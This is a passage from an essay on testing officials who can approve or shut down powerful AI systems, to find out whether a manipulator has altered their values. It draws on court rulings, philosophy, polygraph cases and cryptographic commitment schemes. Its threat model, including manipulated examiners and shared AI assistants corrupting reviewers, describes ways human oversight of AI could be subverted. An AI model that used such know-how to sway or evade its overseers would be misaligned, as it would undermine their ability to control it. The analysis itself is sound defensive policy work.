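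Changing the questions is a more promising defence, and research on cognitive tests gives some idea of how well it works. *Brief International Cognitive Assessment for MS (BICAMS)* distinguishes learning particular items, such as words on a list, from learning how to do the task, which can also help with new items. In *Auto-Global Examination of Mental State (Auto-GEMS)*, the average score of 73 people rose from 78.5 to 80.7 when they repeated the same version of a test within four weeks. Another 39 people took a different version the second time and showed no sign of a practice effect. New items apparently stayed hard, but none of these people had been coached or had anything to gain.

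New versions of a test have to be equivalent to the old ones, which is difficult to achieve. In *Validity and reliability of two alternate versions of the Montreal Cognitive Assessment*, Wong, Yiu and colleagues (2018) replaced the animals, words, numbers and other items in the Hong Kong version that experts thought people would remember. They tested the new versions on 30 healthy older people and 30 with mild impairment. Average scores on the new versions differed from the original by less than half a point. But an individual's scores on different versions could plausibly differ by about five points in either direction, as large as the gap between the healthy and impaired groups' averages. Some of that difference is ordinary variation from month to month.

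The two new versions also differed in accuracy. One scored 0.92 and the other 0.72 on the index that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect test, although the same team wrote both. Only 30 people took each version, so chance may explain part of the gap. An examiner who compares officials' answers with their earlier ones would face this problem at every sitting, because a shift in someone's results could come from the new items instead of new values.

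Nasreddine told The New Republic that the MoCA also wrongly flags about 13 percent of people without impairment (*Cognitive Tests Are Good. The Way Trump Talks About Them Is Bad*). That is not far below the 18 percent false alarm rate in the simplified value test.

Rehearsal probably threatens the MoCA less than it would threaten a value test, because a person whose memory is failing will find it hard to memorise the answers, whereas manipulated values would not impair an official's memory.

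## Court rulings and official reviews of secret checks on public officials

The audits in Brazil and Indonesia checked how officials had spent public money, which few people would deny a government may do. Courts have been warier of checks on an official's body, character or opinions. Three American rulings and a long dispute in Moldova indicate what judges object to in such checks and how much of their objection is to secrecy. None of these cases concerned a test of values, and the law differs between countries, so they are more useful for predicting the arguments an examiner would face than the outcome.

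### Testing people whom nobody suspects

In 1990 the US state of Georgia passed a law requiring candidates for state office, from governor to judge, to pass a drug test. Each candidate had to take a urine test for five kinds of drug in the 30 days before qualifying for the ballot, then submit a certificate of the result. Nothing about the check was secret, and candidates chose the day. Three Libertarian Party candidates sued in 1994, and the US Supreme Court struck the law down by eight votes to one in *Chandler v. Miller* (1997).

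The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and a urine test counts as a search. The government normally needs grounds to suspect the particular person it searches. The Supreme Court had already allowed exceptions for railway workers, customs officers moving into high-risk posts and pupils in school sports, because it saw a special need in each case. Georgia's lawyers admitted that the state had not passed its law because it suspected state officials of using drugs. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg concluded for the majority that Georgia's need for the tests was only symbolic.

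Ginsburg also thought the test couldn't work. She wrote in the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces in full, that the test date "is no secret". Anyone who wasn't severely addicted could stop taking drugs long enough to pass, so the test would neither catch drug users nor deter them from running for office.

An unannounced test would have met this criticism, but the Court would probably still have struck it down. The main objection was that Georgia had shown no concrete danger, which a surprise date would not change. Surprise would also have made the test more intrusive. The lower court that upheld the law stressed that candidates could give the sample at their own doctor's office and decide who saw the result, and a surprise test would be hard to run that way. The Court had upheld random tests of school athletes, but in that case a trial court had found a sharp rise in drug use, with athletes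 among the leaders.

A test of officials' values would face the same difficulty, because nobody has yet documented a case of a manipulator changing an official's values. The stakes might help justify the test. Ginsburg accepted that blanket searches can be reasonable where the risk to public safety is "substantial and real", as at airports, and noted that Georgia's officials typically didn't do high-risk, safety-sensitive work. Someone who can approve or shut down a powerful AI system arguably does. But the Court also asked whether the test would work. A published value test that a manipulator can rehearse would be open to challenge on that ground, as would an unvalidated secret test.

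The majority also distinguished candidates from customs officers, whose work was hard to supervise from day to day, because the press and public watch candidates closely. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, the lone dissenter, found it strange that the Court used candidates' lack of privacy as a reason to uphold their privacy claim. The majority's reason does not apply well to value tampering, for which public scrutiny is a poor substitute for a test. Reporters may notice a politician who uses drugs, but a politician whose values have been tampered with would look like one who had changed their mind.

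The ruling may not apply to a written questionnaire, which might not count as a search. It also would not stop an AI company from testing its own executives, because the Fourth Amendment doesn't restrain private employers.

### Tests disguised as ordinary work

Moldova's parliament passed a law on professional integrity testing in December 2013. Undercover testers posed as members of the public, put officials in invented situations, sometimes offering a bribe, and recorded what they did. Public bodies had to tell their staff that tests might happen, but the testing plan, the testers' identities and which encounters were tests were kept secret. This resembles placing an invented request among the real ones on an official's desk.

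Tilman Hoppe, who supports integrity testing, says in Verfassungsblog's *It's Not a Trap* (2025) that testing had an immediate effect. Officials had reported almost no bribe offers before it began in 2014. Reports then rose to several dozen, which he attributes to the chance that any visitor was a tester, and fell back to almost zero after a court ruling set the programme back. The timing fits his explanation, but he offers no comparison with a place that had no testing.

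Four Communist members of parliament challenged the law in June 2014, according to *Newsletter no. 4* (2014) from LRCM, a Moldovan legal research group. The Constitutional Court asked for advice from the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's panel of experts on constitutional law. In its December 2014 brief, the Commission supported the fight against corruption but found serious faults in the law. The European Court of Human Rights later quoted the Commission's main criticisms in *Cavca v. the Republic of Moldova* (2025).

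The Commission thought the law did too little to require reasonable grounds for testing a particular person. It also doubted that a confidential plan drawn up by the anti-corruption agency or the security service was enough to authorise undercover work. On entrapment, it said that a tester who uses a false identity and approaches a judge for the first time with a corrupt offer is committing a crime, whatever the tester intends, and is therefore provoking one.

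The Venice Commission's other concern was the independence of judges. IPN's *Venice Commission offers opinion on integrity testing* reports that the Commission objected to giving one body such a broad mandate over judges, including those of the Constitutional Court, when a disciplinary board already existed. Compulsory audio or video recording could also intrude on judges' private lives.

In April 2015 the Constitutional Court upheld the idea of testing but struck down some of the law's articles. According to IPN's *Constitutional Court pronounces on testing of professional integrity of judges*, the court's president, Alexandru Tănase, said the state could test every public official and that the problem lay in the method and the institution that carried it out. On the Commission's reading of the law, the judges were deciding whether undercover agents could test them. Hoppe argues that the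 law never covered judges and that a corrupt elite controlled the court. Whoever is right, the case illustrates a problem for value tests, since the people who can strike down a test may be among those it is meant to examine.

The government drafted amendments, which civil society groups criticised in 2016 as poorly developed and poorly argued, according to LRCM (2016). By 2019 the law worked like this:

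1. The anti-corruption agency identified a risk of corruption in a particular public body.
2. A judge reviewed whether testing was necessary and how the agency would do it, and then authorised it.
3. Testers approached staff at random and recorded them.
4. The judge examined the recordings and decided whether each person had passed or failed, or whether the result was inconclusive.
5. The employer could discipline or dismiss anyone who failed, but prosecutors could not use the result in a criminal trial.

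Ivan Cavca, who ran a local office of the environmental inspectorate, went through this process in May 2019. A caller reported illegal tree felling, and Cavca found a man with a chainsaw who had just cut down a tree. The man, an undercover tester, offered him various items to overlook the offence. Cavca refused and fined him. When the tester came to the office with proof of payment and again offered the chainsaw, Cavca accepted it. The judge ruled, without hearing Cavca, that he had failed the test. Cavca had no way to appeal, and the inspectorate dismissed him.

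Cavca argued in court that the tester had entrapped him and that nobody had told him such tests could happen. The courts did not address either argument, although Moldova's Supreme Court had reinstated another official in 2016 because the employer had given no such notice. In December 2021 the Constitutional Court struck down the rules that kept officials out of the hearing on their own test results. The ruling did not help Cavca because it covered only future cases and the person who had brought the complaint.

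The European Court of Human Rights found that Moldova had denied Cavca a fair hearing. It did not object to secret testing as such. It said that creating an artificial situation to see how an official reacts is not in itself entrapment, and that the authorities don't need to suspect the individual if they can prove a risk of corruption in the group. But they must provide strong safeguards at every stage, including the official's right to challenge the result in court. The judges did not decide whether the tester had entrapped Cavca, because the unfair procedure was enough to decide the case.

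That leaves examiners without a clear limit. Hoppe suggests that testers may repeat an offer to an official who hasn't firmly refused, but should not offer far more than the usual bribe or play on the official's emotions. Value tests probably need a stricter rule, because they are meant to detect a change that somebody else caused. An examiner who kept sending an invented request with better arguments each time would be measuring how persuadable the official is. If the arguments worked, the test might even cause such a change, much as the choice blindness experiments did.

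### Evidence and scores that people cannot check

William Greene was general manager of a company that made flight simulators and rocket launchers for the US Navy. In 1951 a military board revoked his security clearance over alleged links with Communists in the 1940s. A review board heard him and his witnesses and cleared him for secret work, but in 1953 the Secretary of the Navy barred him again without a hearing. The company had to let him go, and his pay fell from $18,000 a year to less than $5,000.

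Greene got a new hearing a year later. He could see a list of general charges, but not the informants' names or statements. Members of such boards didn't meet the informants and normally relied on an investigator's summary of what they had said.

Some of the charges looked much weaker once Greene could answer them. He had put money into a radio station whose owners were supposedly Communist sympathisers, and he explained that he liked classical music and thought the station was a good investment. He had attended a dinner given by an alleged Communist front, but so had several Supreme Court justices. When an unnamed associate accused him of repeating his ex-wife's political arguments, however, he had no way to show that the person misremembered or bore a grudge.

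In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Greene. Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that when government action seriously injures someone and depends on disputed facts, the government must disclose its evidence so that the person can show it is untrue. But the Court held only that neither Congress nor the president had authorised a programme that cost people their jobs without letting them confront their accusers. It left open whether an explicit law could authorise one. Justice John Marshall Harlan agreed with the result but complained that Warren had discussed the question he claimed to leave undecided.

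Justice Tom Clark dissented, arguing that nobody has a constitutional right to see military secrets, so the government may withdraw access whenever it likes. A government could say the same of officials who control powerful AI systems, since nobody has a right to that job either. Clark's argument had some success in 1961, when the Court let a military commander bar a cook from a government site without a hearing, as Annenberg Classroom's *Government Employment Can Be Denied Without Hearing* describes. Although *Greene* states a strong principle, it would therefore do little to stop a secret value test that a legislature has expressly approved.

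From 2011 the Houston school district rated many of its teachers with a secret formula owned by the software company SAS. The formula compared the progress of a teacher's pupils on standardised tests with the state average, then divided the difference by its margin of error. A result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five categories. The district aimed for at least 85 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective to leave, but in practice between 20 and 25 percent left each year.

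SAS treated the formula as a trade secret and wouldn't show it to the teachers or the district, which never checked the scores. The teachers' union and nine teachers sued. Their expert had far more access to the code than a teacher would get, and still couldn't reproduce the scores. The district also refused to correct individual mistakes promptly, because it would have had to pay for a new analysis of every teacher, which could have changed everyone else's score.

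In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas allowed the main claim to go to trial. Judge Stephen Smith relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after drug tests. The laboratory had explained its methods and its director had answered questions, but an appeals court held that the process was unfair because the samples no longer existed and the men couldn't have them retested. Smith thought the teachers had an even better case, because the Houston formula was a new and disputed way to measure something intangible, whereas a urine test detects a physical substance by a routine method. His reasoning could apply even more strongly to a value test.

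Smith did not order SAS to reveal its formula. He wrote that if a public body bases dismissals on a secret formula that denies people a fair process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secret alone. The two sides settled in October 2017. According to the American Federation of Teachers, the settlement effectively ended dismissals based on the scores, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the standards Smith described.

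Smith rejected the teachers' other claims. The teachers said the scores were biased and unstable, and he replied that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools" that achieve only a little, as long as the tools are rationally linked to their purpose. They also said the standard was too vague, and he answered that general information about the system was enough notice. A court that followed his reasoning might uphold a very inaccurate value test if officials could check that the examiner had calculated their results correctly.

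### Which secrets the objections concern

The objections in these cases attach to different parts of a test:

| Objection | Where it came up | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| No grounds for suspicion | Georgia, Moldova | Any test, secret or published |
| No notice | Moldova | Hiding from staff that tests take place |
| Entrapment | Moldova | Tests disguised as real work |
| No chance to contest the result | *Greene*, Houston, Moldova | Secret evidence, secret scoring and closed hearings |
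| Threat to independent office | Moldova | Control of the test by another branch of government |

None of these objections applies to keeping items secret until the sitting. If anything, *Chandler* supports secrecy at that stage, because the known date was one of the reasons the test failed. But no judge in these cases had to consider a secret questionnaire, so the cases show only that the usual objections are about other things.

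However, once an examiner uses the answers against an official, the items become evidence, and the official needs to see them to explain, for instance, that a question was ambiguous or that a new regulation had changed the right answer. Showing the items again reveals little, because the official saw them during the test. Disclosing invented requests reveals more, because an official who contests the result has to learn which requests were false and may then recognise the next ones. Revealing testers' identities causes the same problem. Hoppe points out that testers need a lot of training and can't easily be replaced, although courts can hear undercover witnesses without naming them.

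The scoring rule is harder to deal with. Earlier sections gave good reasons to show it only to trusted reviewers, but the Houston ruling suggests that this secrecy would be unfair to an official who lost their job because of the score. Examiners might avoid the conflict by using a flag only to open an inquiry. Smith noted a Wisconsin decision that let a judge consult a secret risk score in sentencing, as long as the score didn't decide the sentence.

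That defence works only if the inquiry is real. Houston also claimed that its score was just one factor, but Smith didn't believe it because the district had set a target for removing teachers with low scores. An inquiry that nearly always confirmed the flag would raise much the same doubt. This is a serious risk when so many flags are false alarms and investigators have no better test.

The scoring method also affects how easily an official can check the result. In Houston, one mistake could alter every teacher's score because the formula compared teachers with one another. A value test that compares each official's answers with their own earlier answers avoids most of this problem. An independent expert could rescore it using only the official's two sets of answers and the scoring rule, and would need other people's data only to check the threshold.

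Hiding the method altogether would be hardest to defend. If an examiner secretly timed each answer and treated slow replies to certain questions as suspicious, an official wouldn't know to explain that a reply was slow because the phone had rung. Even the air traffic controllers, who knew how the laboratory worked and could question its director, had too little information for a fair hearing.

The threat to independent office depends mainly on who runs the test. A government that controlled a published value test could still use it to harass judges or regulators. Secrecy makes this harder to detect, because outsiders can't tell whether the examiner chose certain people or test items to catch opponents. A public lottery like Brazil's would keep the examiner from choosing whom to test, but not which items to use. The United Nations anti-corruption handbook, which the European judges quoted,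 also recommends random testing so that being tested does not imply an accusation.

Elected officials need separate treatment because a test can limit whom voters may choose. Georgia's law kept anyone without a drug-test certificate off the ballot, even if voters would have elected them. A value test used in the same way would let the examiner decide which opinions voters may choose between. A test after the election that led only to an inquiry would interfere much less.

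### Freedom of thought

Greene's case came closest to a test of values, because the board wanted to know his political sympathies, whereas Georgia tested urine, Moldova tested conduct and Houston scored pupils' results. Board members asked Greene about a friend's report that he had been reading pro-Communist books, and about a conversation in which he had supposedly agreed that China's revolutionaries were really agrarian reformers. One charge was that he had shared his wife's opinions during their marriage.

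An examiner of values could ask an official questions very similar to those Greene's board asked about reading and conversations, to find out whether a change in values was honest. The board was looking for disloyalty, while the examiner would be looking for a victim of manipulation, but the official might find the two inquiries hard to tell apart.

The European Convention on Human Rights allows governments to limit how people act on their religion or beliefs, but not what they believe. Moldova's tests mostly examined actions, although the European Court of Human Rights observed that the law punished the attitude Cavca had shown during the test rather than a specific prohibited act. That observation does not imply that governments may test attitudes in general, because the attitude in question was a willingness to break a rule that every official has a duty to keep. Officials have no comparable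 duty to keep the same views about when to switch off an AI system.

The best answer to the objection is that tampering with an official's values is itself an attack on freedom of thought, so a test that exposes it protects the official. This is persuasive when the official's values really were tampered with, but much less so when the official honestly changed their mind and now faces an inquiry. With a test as inaccurate as the invented one, most of the people flagged would have honestly changed their minds or been flagged by chance. Even a real victim who sincerely holds the altered values might see the inquiry as the attack.

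Comparing officials with their own past answers removes the pressure to agree with the government but creates pressure never to change their views. An examiner could reduce that pressure by testing only decisions tied to the duties of the post, such as whether an official approves a system that has failed a required inspection. Such a test would be more like Moldova's and easier to defend in court, but it would not detect manipulation of anything else the official cares about.

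Moldova's Constitutional Court accepted undercover tests in principle, but it later struck down compulsory lie detector tests for candidates to lead the National Integrity Authority, as reported in MOLDPRES's *Moldovan top court declares unconstitutional lie detector test for aspirants* (2018). The 2018 decision doesn't show how the court would treat a test of values, because lie detectors are open to objections unrelated to freedom of thought, such as their error rate.

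Secrecy can both harm and protect freedom of thought. If officials don't know which opinions the examiner is watching, they may become cautious about all of them. If the examiner publishes the scoring rule, the government has in effect issued a list of suspect opinions, which people outside government may also learn to avoid. Secret scoring avoids this, but makes it easier for a government to turn the test into a check on political loyalty without anyone noticing.

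## Arguments and survey evidence on the legitimacy of secret checks

A government can treat officials badly even when its checks on them are lawful. Philosophers have long asked when a government may act on secret rules, and their answers depend heavily on which part of the rule is secret.

### Kant's publicity test

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed a test for actions that affect other people's rights. Under this test, an action is unjust if announcing the principle behind it, which he called its maxim, would defeat the action's purpose or turn everyone against it. One of his examples is a large state that plans to absorb a small neighbour. If it announced the plan, the small states would unite against it, which Kant took as a sign that the plan was wrong.

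An examiner who announced next Tuesday's 20 items would also defeat the purpose of the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) points out that police would defeat the purpose of a raid on the mafia by announcing its date, but hardly anyone thinks that makes the raid unjust. The police can announce that they sometimes raid criminals without warning, and the raids still work. An examiner can likewise announce that officials will face questions they haven't seen. A publicly adopted policy of secret items therefore seems to pass Kant's publicity test.

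Kant never said how general the maxim should be. A maxim as broad as "Officials may hide whatever a legitimate goal requires" can also be announced without defeating its purpose, yet it would excuse almost anything. The philosopher David Luban suggests asking why publicity would defeat a plan, and counting that against the plan only if the people who would frustrate it have good moral reasons to do so.

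Luban's version works fairly well for value tests. If the examiner published the next items, a manipulator would spoil the test, and manipulators have no right to succeed. Suppose the examiner secretly flags anyone who has come to disagree with the government, while telling officials that the test is meant to detect manipulation. Publishing that rule would also ruin the test, because officials would justifiably lie or refuse to take part.

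Hiding the test's existence is harder to defend. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that an action that would be wrong if done openly could sometimes be right if done secretly, and that people should keep this opinion fairly quiet. A government that tested its officials' values and denied doing so would be following Sidgwick, and announcing the policy would end it.

Invented requests are a milder case if officials know that some requests are false. US agencies sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists, because either answer would reveal what they are protecting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that a rule allowing such refusals can be public, provided that people can debate the permitted grounds and there are procedural checks. Under the same conditions, an examiner could decline to say which of last month's requests were invented, at least until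 someone used the result against an official.

Passing Kant's test doesn't show that a policy is just. He meant it only to rule actions out, and he noted that anyone with decidedly superior power has no need to conceal their plans. A government strong enough to force an unfair value test on its staff could announce it openly.

### What Rawls would require

The American philosopher John Rawls asked for more than Kant did. He thought principles of justice should serve as a public standard. Everyone should know the rules and know that others know them, the rules should be clear enough for people to tell what they must do, and people should be able to check roughly how far the rules are followed. Rawls had the basic institutions of a society in mind, so applying these requirements to a test for officials stretches them beyond their intended use.

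Still, secret items meet more of his standard than one might expect. An untampered official only has to turn up and answer honestly, and can know that without seeing the questions. Compliance is harder to check. Rawls rejected principles that share out welfare partly because nobody can measure welfare accurately enough to apply them in public. The requirement that officials be free of value tampering has the same defect, since neither the official nor anyone else can tell for certain whether it is met. A validated test would fix this defect, but publishing the items would not.

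The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that justice often requires things nobody can check. If a husband says his back hurts too much to do the washing up, his wife can't tell how bad the pain is, but couples should still share the housework fairly. Cohen thought a good-faith effort was enough. Rawls's defenders can reply that good faith is enough when a norm requires little sacrifice compared with the good it does, but that as the sacrifices grow, people have a stronger claim to know exactly what they must do and whether others are doing their part.

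If that reply is right, how much an examiner may hide depends on the consequences of a flag. Officials might reasonably accept a good deal of secrecy about a test if being flagged leads to a conversation with a colleague, but much less if it can end a career.

An examiner can also be fully open about some things without helping a manipulator. Woods (2018), in *The Transparency Tax*, separates what a law requires from the reasons for it. Drivers can understand a rule to stop at stop signs without knowing whether lawmakers adopted it for safety, traffic flow or the benefit of local shops. Woods argues that governments can be open about obligations while avoiding the political drawbacks of explaining every motive. The motive for a value test would hardly be secret, but the same separation applies to its contents. The examiner can publish who must take the test, how often, who sees the answers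 and what happens after a flag, without revealing which answers count as signs of manipulation.

The officials' answers should stay confidential, though. James Madison said that if the convention that drafted the US Constitution had met in public, delegates would have felt bound to keep the positions they had taken, whereas in private they could give way to a better argument. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in a study of central banks that publishing meeting minutes made expert advisers less likely to voice dissent. Officials who knew that the public would read their answers would have a similar reason to repeat the answers they gave last year.

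Openness can also distort the examiner's behaviour. Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance* develops the philosopher Onora O'Neill's complaint that transparency leads people to hide their real reasons and invent others for the public. An examiner who had to defend every test item in the press might choose items that sound reasonable over items that detect tampering. This risk is smaller when specialists review the items instead.

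### Dan-Cohen's soundproof rooms

The law professor Meir Dan-Cohen gave an influential account in *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (1984) of how a legal system might gain by telling officials something it doesn't tell the public. He separated rules that guide the public's behaviour from rules that guide the officials who judge it. He asked the reader to imagine the two groups in separate soundproof rooms, so that lawmakers could send each a different message.

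His main example is duress, where someone commits a crime because another person threatened them. If the law publicly excuses duress, people may give in to threats more easily. If the law refuses the excuse, courts punish people for giving in when the judge might have done the same. Soundproof rooms remove the conflict because lawmakers can tell the public never to commit the crime and tell judges to spare anyone who acted under duress. Real societies only approximate this, because the public overhears some of the judges' rules and can guess others from the verdicts.

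A value test's scoring rule fits the scheme. Officials know they should answer honestly and report attempts to manipulate them, but only the examiner knows that five telltale answers trigger a flag. A manipulator that learns the threshold will aim for four telltale answers to avoid the flag.

But in the duress example, the hidden rule is kinder than the public one. Dan-Cohen observes that people are unlikely to complain when they are spared a punishment they expected. An official investigated under a rule they have never seen does have a complaint. His argument therefore supports hidden leniency, such as quietly ignoring an official's first flag, more than it supports hidden strictness. He concludes that the practice is compatible with the rule of law but leaves moral dilemmas that the law can't escape.

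*A Reply to Professor Meir Dan-Cohen* (1986) cites Jewish law as a tradition in which every citizen was meant to be learned enough to understand both kinds of rule. An examiner who followed that ideal would teach officials the scoring rule and keep only the test items secret.

### What people accept from an employer

Rawls defends publicity partly on the practical ground that people are more likely to support institutions they see as just. No survey appears to have asked officials how they would feel about a secret value test, so the nearest evidence comes from research on job applicants and employees.

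In a 2004 meta-analysis of 86 samples and 48,750 people, Hausknecht, Day and Thomas found that applicants preferred interviews and work samples to cognitive ability tests, and preferred those to personality and honesty tests. Applicants' views of a procedure's fairness depended strongly on whether it seemed relevant to the job. A value test would start near the bottom of that ranking. Using realistic cases from the official's own work would probably make the test seem fairer, and would reveal little that a manipulator couldn't guess. A hidden method, such as timing the answers, would make it seem less fair, because officials couldn't see what it had to do with their work.

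Applicants also saw a selection process as fairer when they received an explanation of it, according to a 2009 meta-analysis of 26 samples by Truxillo and colleagues. In a small 1989 experiment on drug testing, Stone and Kotch found that workers objected less when the employer gave advance notice and when a positive result led to counselling instead of dismissal.

The preference for notice creates a problem for examiners, because a manipulator who knows the date can prepare the official just beforehand, when preparation works best. A compromise would be to tell officials that they will be tested within the next three months, without giving the date.

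None of these results concerns a secret test of values or an appeal against one. Applicants can also take a job elsewhere, and researchers mostly don't survey people who have just lost a career because of a false positive. In any case, acceptance of a test is an imperfect guide to its legitimacy, since an examiner could gain acceptance by exaggerating the test's accuracy.

### Polygraphs at the FBI and the Pentagon

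Whoever controls a secret test can change what it is for. In April 2025 the FBI confirmed that it had begun using polygraphs to find the source of leaks. That July, the New York Times reported that examiners had asked some senior employees whether they had said anything negative about the bureau's director, Kash Patel. Finding a leak doesn't require that question. Employees who dislike the director may be more likely to leak, but using the question for that reason treats ordinary criticism as a sign of leaking. Critics were still objecting in 2026, when Techdirt published *Kash Patel’s ‘Leadership’ Is Pretty Much Just Libel Lawsuits And Lie Detectors*.

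The Pentagon also threatened to use polygraphs in a leak investigation in March 2025, and reportedly did use them in August 2026. Williams (2026), in *Pentagon Gives Polygraph Tests to 50 Joint Staff Members in Leak Hunt*, summarises reports that investigators tested about 50 of the 1,500 to 2,000 people on the Joint Staff, which helps coordinate US military operations. The questions concerned leaks to journalists about the war with Iran and shrinking missile stocks. CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* reports that the group included some of the military's highest-ranking officials.

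The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wouldn't discuss the investigation but said protecting classified information is essential to the safety of the country and its troops. The polygraph tests also seemed meant to discourage other staff from talking to the press, officials familiar with them told reporters. Donald Guter, a retired admiral who was once the Navy's top lawyer, said he had never seen polygraph testing so broad or at such a senior level.

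The Pentagon's stated reason is serious, and whether someone passed classified information to a reporter is a question of fact, but a polygraph is a weak way to answer it. Suppose one of the 50 was a leaker and the examiners used the National Research Council's more sensitive threshold, which failed 16 percent of loyal staff. About eight innocent people would fail, and the leaker would still have a one in five chance of passing. The council based its figures on a more accurate polygraph than it expected in practice, although a test about one specific leak may be more accurate than general screening.

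The choice of whom to test also matters. Williams notes that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff was not among those chosen, and that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had reportedly fired or blocked the promotion of more than 80 generals and admirals. There may be good reasons for both, but outsiders can't tell whether the tests are part of a leak inquiry or a purge when the people who select the examinees also decide the examinees' careers and don't publicly explain how they select them.

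A value test would be easier to misuse, because "sound values" has no fixed meaning. A government might even misuse it in good faith. Ministers convinced that a war is just could easily believe that an official who has turned against it must have been manipulated.

### An examiner with its own agenda

The invented 20-item test illustrates the harm a dishonest examiner could do. An honest examiner would flag officials who give at least five telltale answers. Over a year with four independent sittings, about 79 percent of untampered officials would give three or more at least once by chance. An examiner who could announce after a sitting that the threshold had been three all along would have a case against all of these officials and could choose which ones to pursue.

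Examiners may also be manipulated, since anyone trying to change officials' values has an even better reason to change those of the people who test them. A manipulated examiner could leak the test items, or could come to see the manipulator's values as normal and flag the officials who had kept their own. Comparing officials' answers with their own past answers limits the second risk, but someone still has to decide which changes are suspicious, and a manipulated examiner could count a change in one direction as growth and a change in the other as damage.

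Reviewers who don't work for the examiner are the obvious safeguard. Suppose there are three, any two can block a flag or a change to the rules, and each has a 10 percent chance of having been corrupted. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least two have been corrupted is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

If all three rely on the same AI assistant, the chances are not independent, and the true figure could be close to 10 percent. It would be sensible for different institutions to appoint the reviewers, and for the reviewers to use different AI systems, or none while they do this work.

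The reviewers could also check for political bias without knowing of any real case of tampering. They could write pairs of answer sheets for invented officials, one who has become more willing to shut AI systems down and one who has become less willing by the same amount, and mix them in with the real sheets. An examiner who flagged shifts in one direction much more often than shifts in the other would have to explain why. The explanation could be innocent, for instance if manipulators really do push mostly in one direction.

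Officials who fail should be able to appeal by taking a second test, with new items and a different examiner. If errors on the two tests were independent, an untampered official's chance of failing both would be about 0.2 percent, but more tampered officials would escape detection.

A second test does little for officials who have honestly changed their minds, because they will probably fail again. They need a hearing where they can explain what they read and whom they talked to. The second test should follow soon after the first, because an examinee who is hiding something and has just failed has reason to rehearse.

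### Committing to the test in advance

Delayed disclosure lets outsiders see what the examiner did, but only afterwards, when the examiner could have rewritten the rules to suit the results. A cryptographic hash prevents this. It is a short fingerprint of a file that anyone can compute from the file but nobody can work backwards. An examiner could use one as follows:

1. The examiner writes a file containing the 20 items, the telltale answers to each, the threshold of five and a long random number.
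2. The examiner runs the file through SHA-256, a public hash function that turns any file into a string of 64 characters. The same file always produces the same string, and altering a single comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same string.
3. Before the sitting, the examiner prints the string in an official gazette or a newspaper, where nobody can quietly replace it.
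4. The officials sit the test, and the examiner scores it.
5. After a fixed delay, say a year, the examiner publishes the whole file, including the random number.
6. Anyone can now run the published file through SHA-256. If the result matches the printed string, the examiner settled the items and the scoring rule before seeing any answers.

The random number stops people from guessing the threshold by creating far too many possible files to try. Without it, a manipulator who had stolen the items and the list of telltale answers could try every threshold from 0 to 20 and see which one produced the printed string.

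An official who fails shouldn't have to wait a year. The examiner could show the file privately to the official's own expert, who could check it against the printed string to confirm that nobody wrote the rule for the hearing. A scoring rule that the examiner wants to keep using could go in a separate file with its own string. The examiner could show that file to reviewers and to experts in appeals, and publish it only when replacing the rule.

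A matching string proves very little else. The items could still be badly written, and the scoring rule could be useless or openly partisan. The string also doesn't show that the items stayed secret or that the examiner gave every official the same ones. Officials can compare the published items with what they remember, but only someone with access to the answer sheets can check that the examiner applied the scoring rule correctly. A dishonest examiner could also print strings for several different files and later reveal whichever file suited best, so the examiner must print exactly one string per file, in one agreed place. The method can't force the examiner to publish the file when the year is up, although everyone would notice if it weren't published.

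The string also does not show that the examiner chose the items fairly. An examiner who knew that an official had recently changed their mind about copying AI systems could fill the test with questions about copying. A public lottery just before the test would prevent that. The examiner would first number all 2,000 items in the bank, add a separate random number to each, and print the 2,000 resulting strings. The lottery would then pick 20 item numbers. Afterwards, the examiner could reveal those 20 items, and anyone could check them against the printed list while the other 1,980 stayed secret.

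### New York's law on admissions tests

The best precedent for delayed disclosure is a law New York State passed in 1979. Education Week (1990) reports that a coalition of consumer and civil rights groups lobbied hard for it. ETS, which runs the GRE, lobbied against it and warned that it would make tests more expensive. The law made test companies give the state their admissions tests, along with any studies of the tests' validity and fairness. Candidates could get a copy of the questions, their own answers and the correct ones.

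As a general rule, New York Education Law's *Disclosure of Test Contents* (2023) still requires the testing company to file the questions, the acceptable answers and the rules for converting raw scores into reported ones within 30 days after the release of results.

After test makers began releasing their questions, outsiders soon found mistakes. In 1981, a Florida student named Daniel Lowen showed that the official answer to a geometry problem on the PSAT, a practice version of the SAT, was wrong, and ETS raised the scores of about 240,000 students. Critics of a value test couldn't prove an answer wrong this way, but they could point out questions that were ambiguous or that a change in the law had made obsolete.

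Disclosure used up questions, because a company can't reuse a test once it has disclosed it. When the College Board, which owns the SAT, challenged the law in 1990, it said that disclosure meant spending a lot of time, expertise and money on tests for a single use. The College Board had an interest in making the law look expensive, but it did give the SAT less often in New York, four times a year compared with six elsewhere (Education Week, 1990).

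Earlier that year, a federal judge had ruled that the law conflicted with copyright. An appeals court set that decision aside in 1991, and the law survived with looser requirements. In the version reproduced by LegalFix, the College Board must disclose four SAT tests if it holds the exam in the state on seven or more regular dates a year, and three if it holds the exam on four to six. For the SAT Subject Tests, the text published by the New York State Senate requires only a complete sample test.

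A value test could probably be disclosed more fully than the SAT. If all officials get the same 20 new items at each of four tests a year, publishing everything uses up 80 items a year, and a bank of 2,000 would last 25 years. Giving each official a different set would use up the bank much faster, and practicing on published items might also help officials with the unpublished ones.

Full disclosure also creates a problem here that it doesn't create for admissions tests. An examiner who wants to know whether an official's views have changed will sometimes need to ask the same question twice, and can't safely do that once the question is public. The examiner could adapt New York's later compromise by publishing 15 of the 20 items after a year and keeping five for repeated use, showing those five only to the reviewers and to any official who contests a result.

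New York's legislators never applied this remedy to tests of public officials. The definitions in *N.Y. Education Law Section 340* limit the law to admissions tests that candidates pay for and expressly exempt federal, state and local civil service exams.
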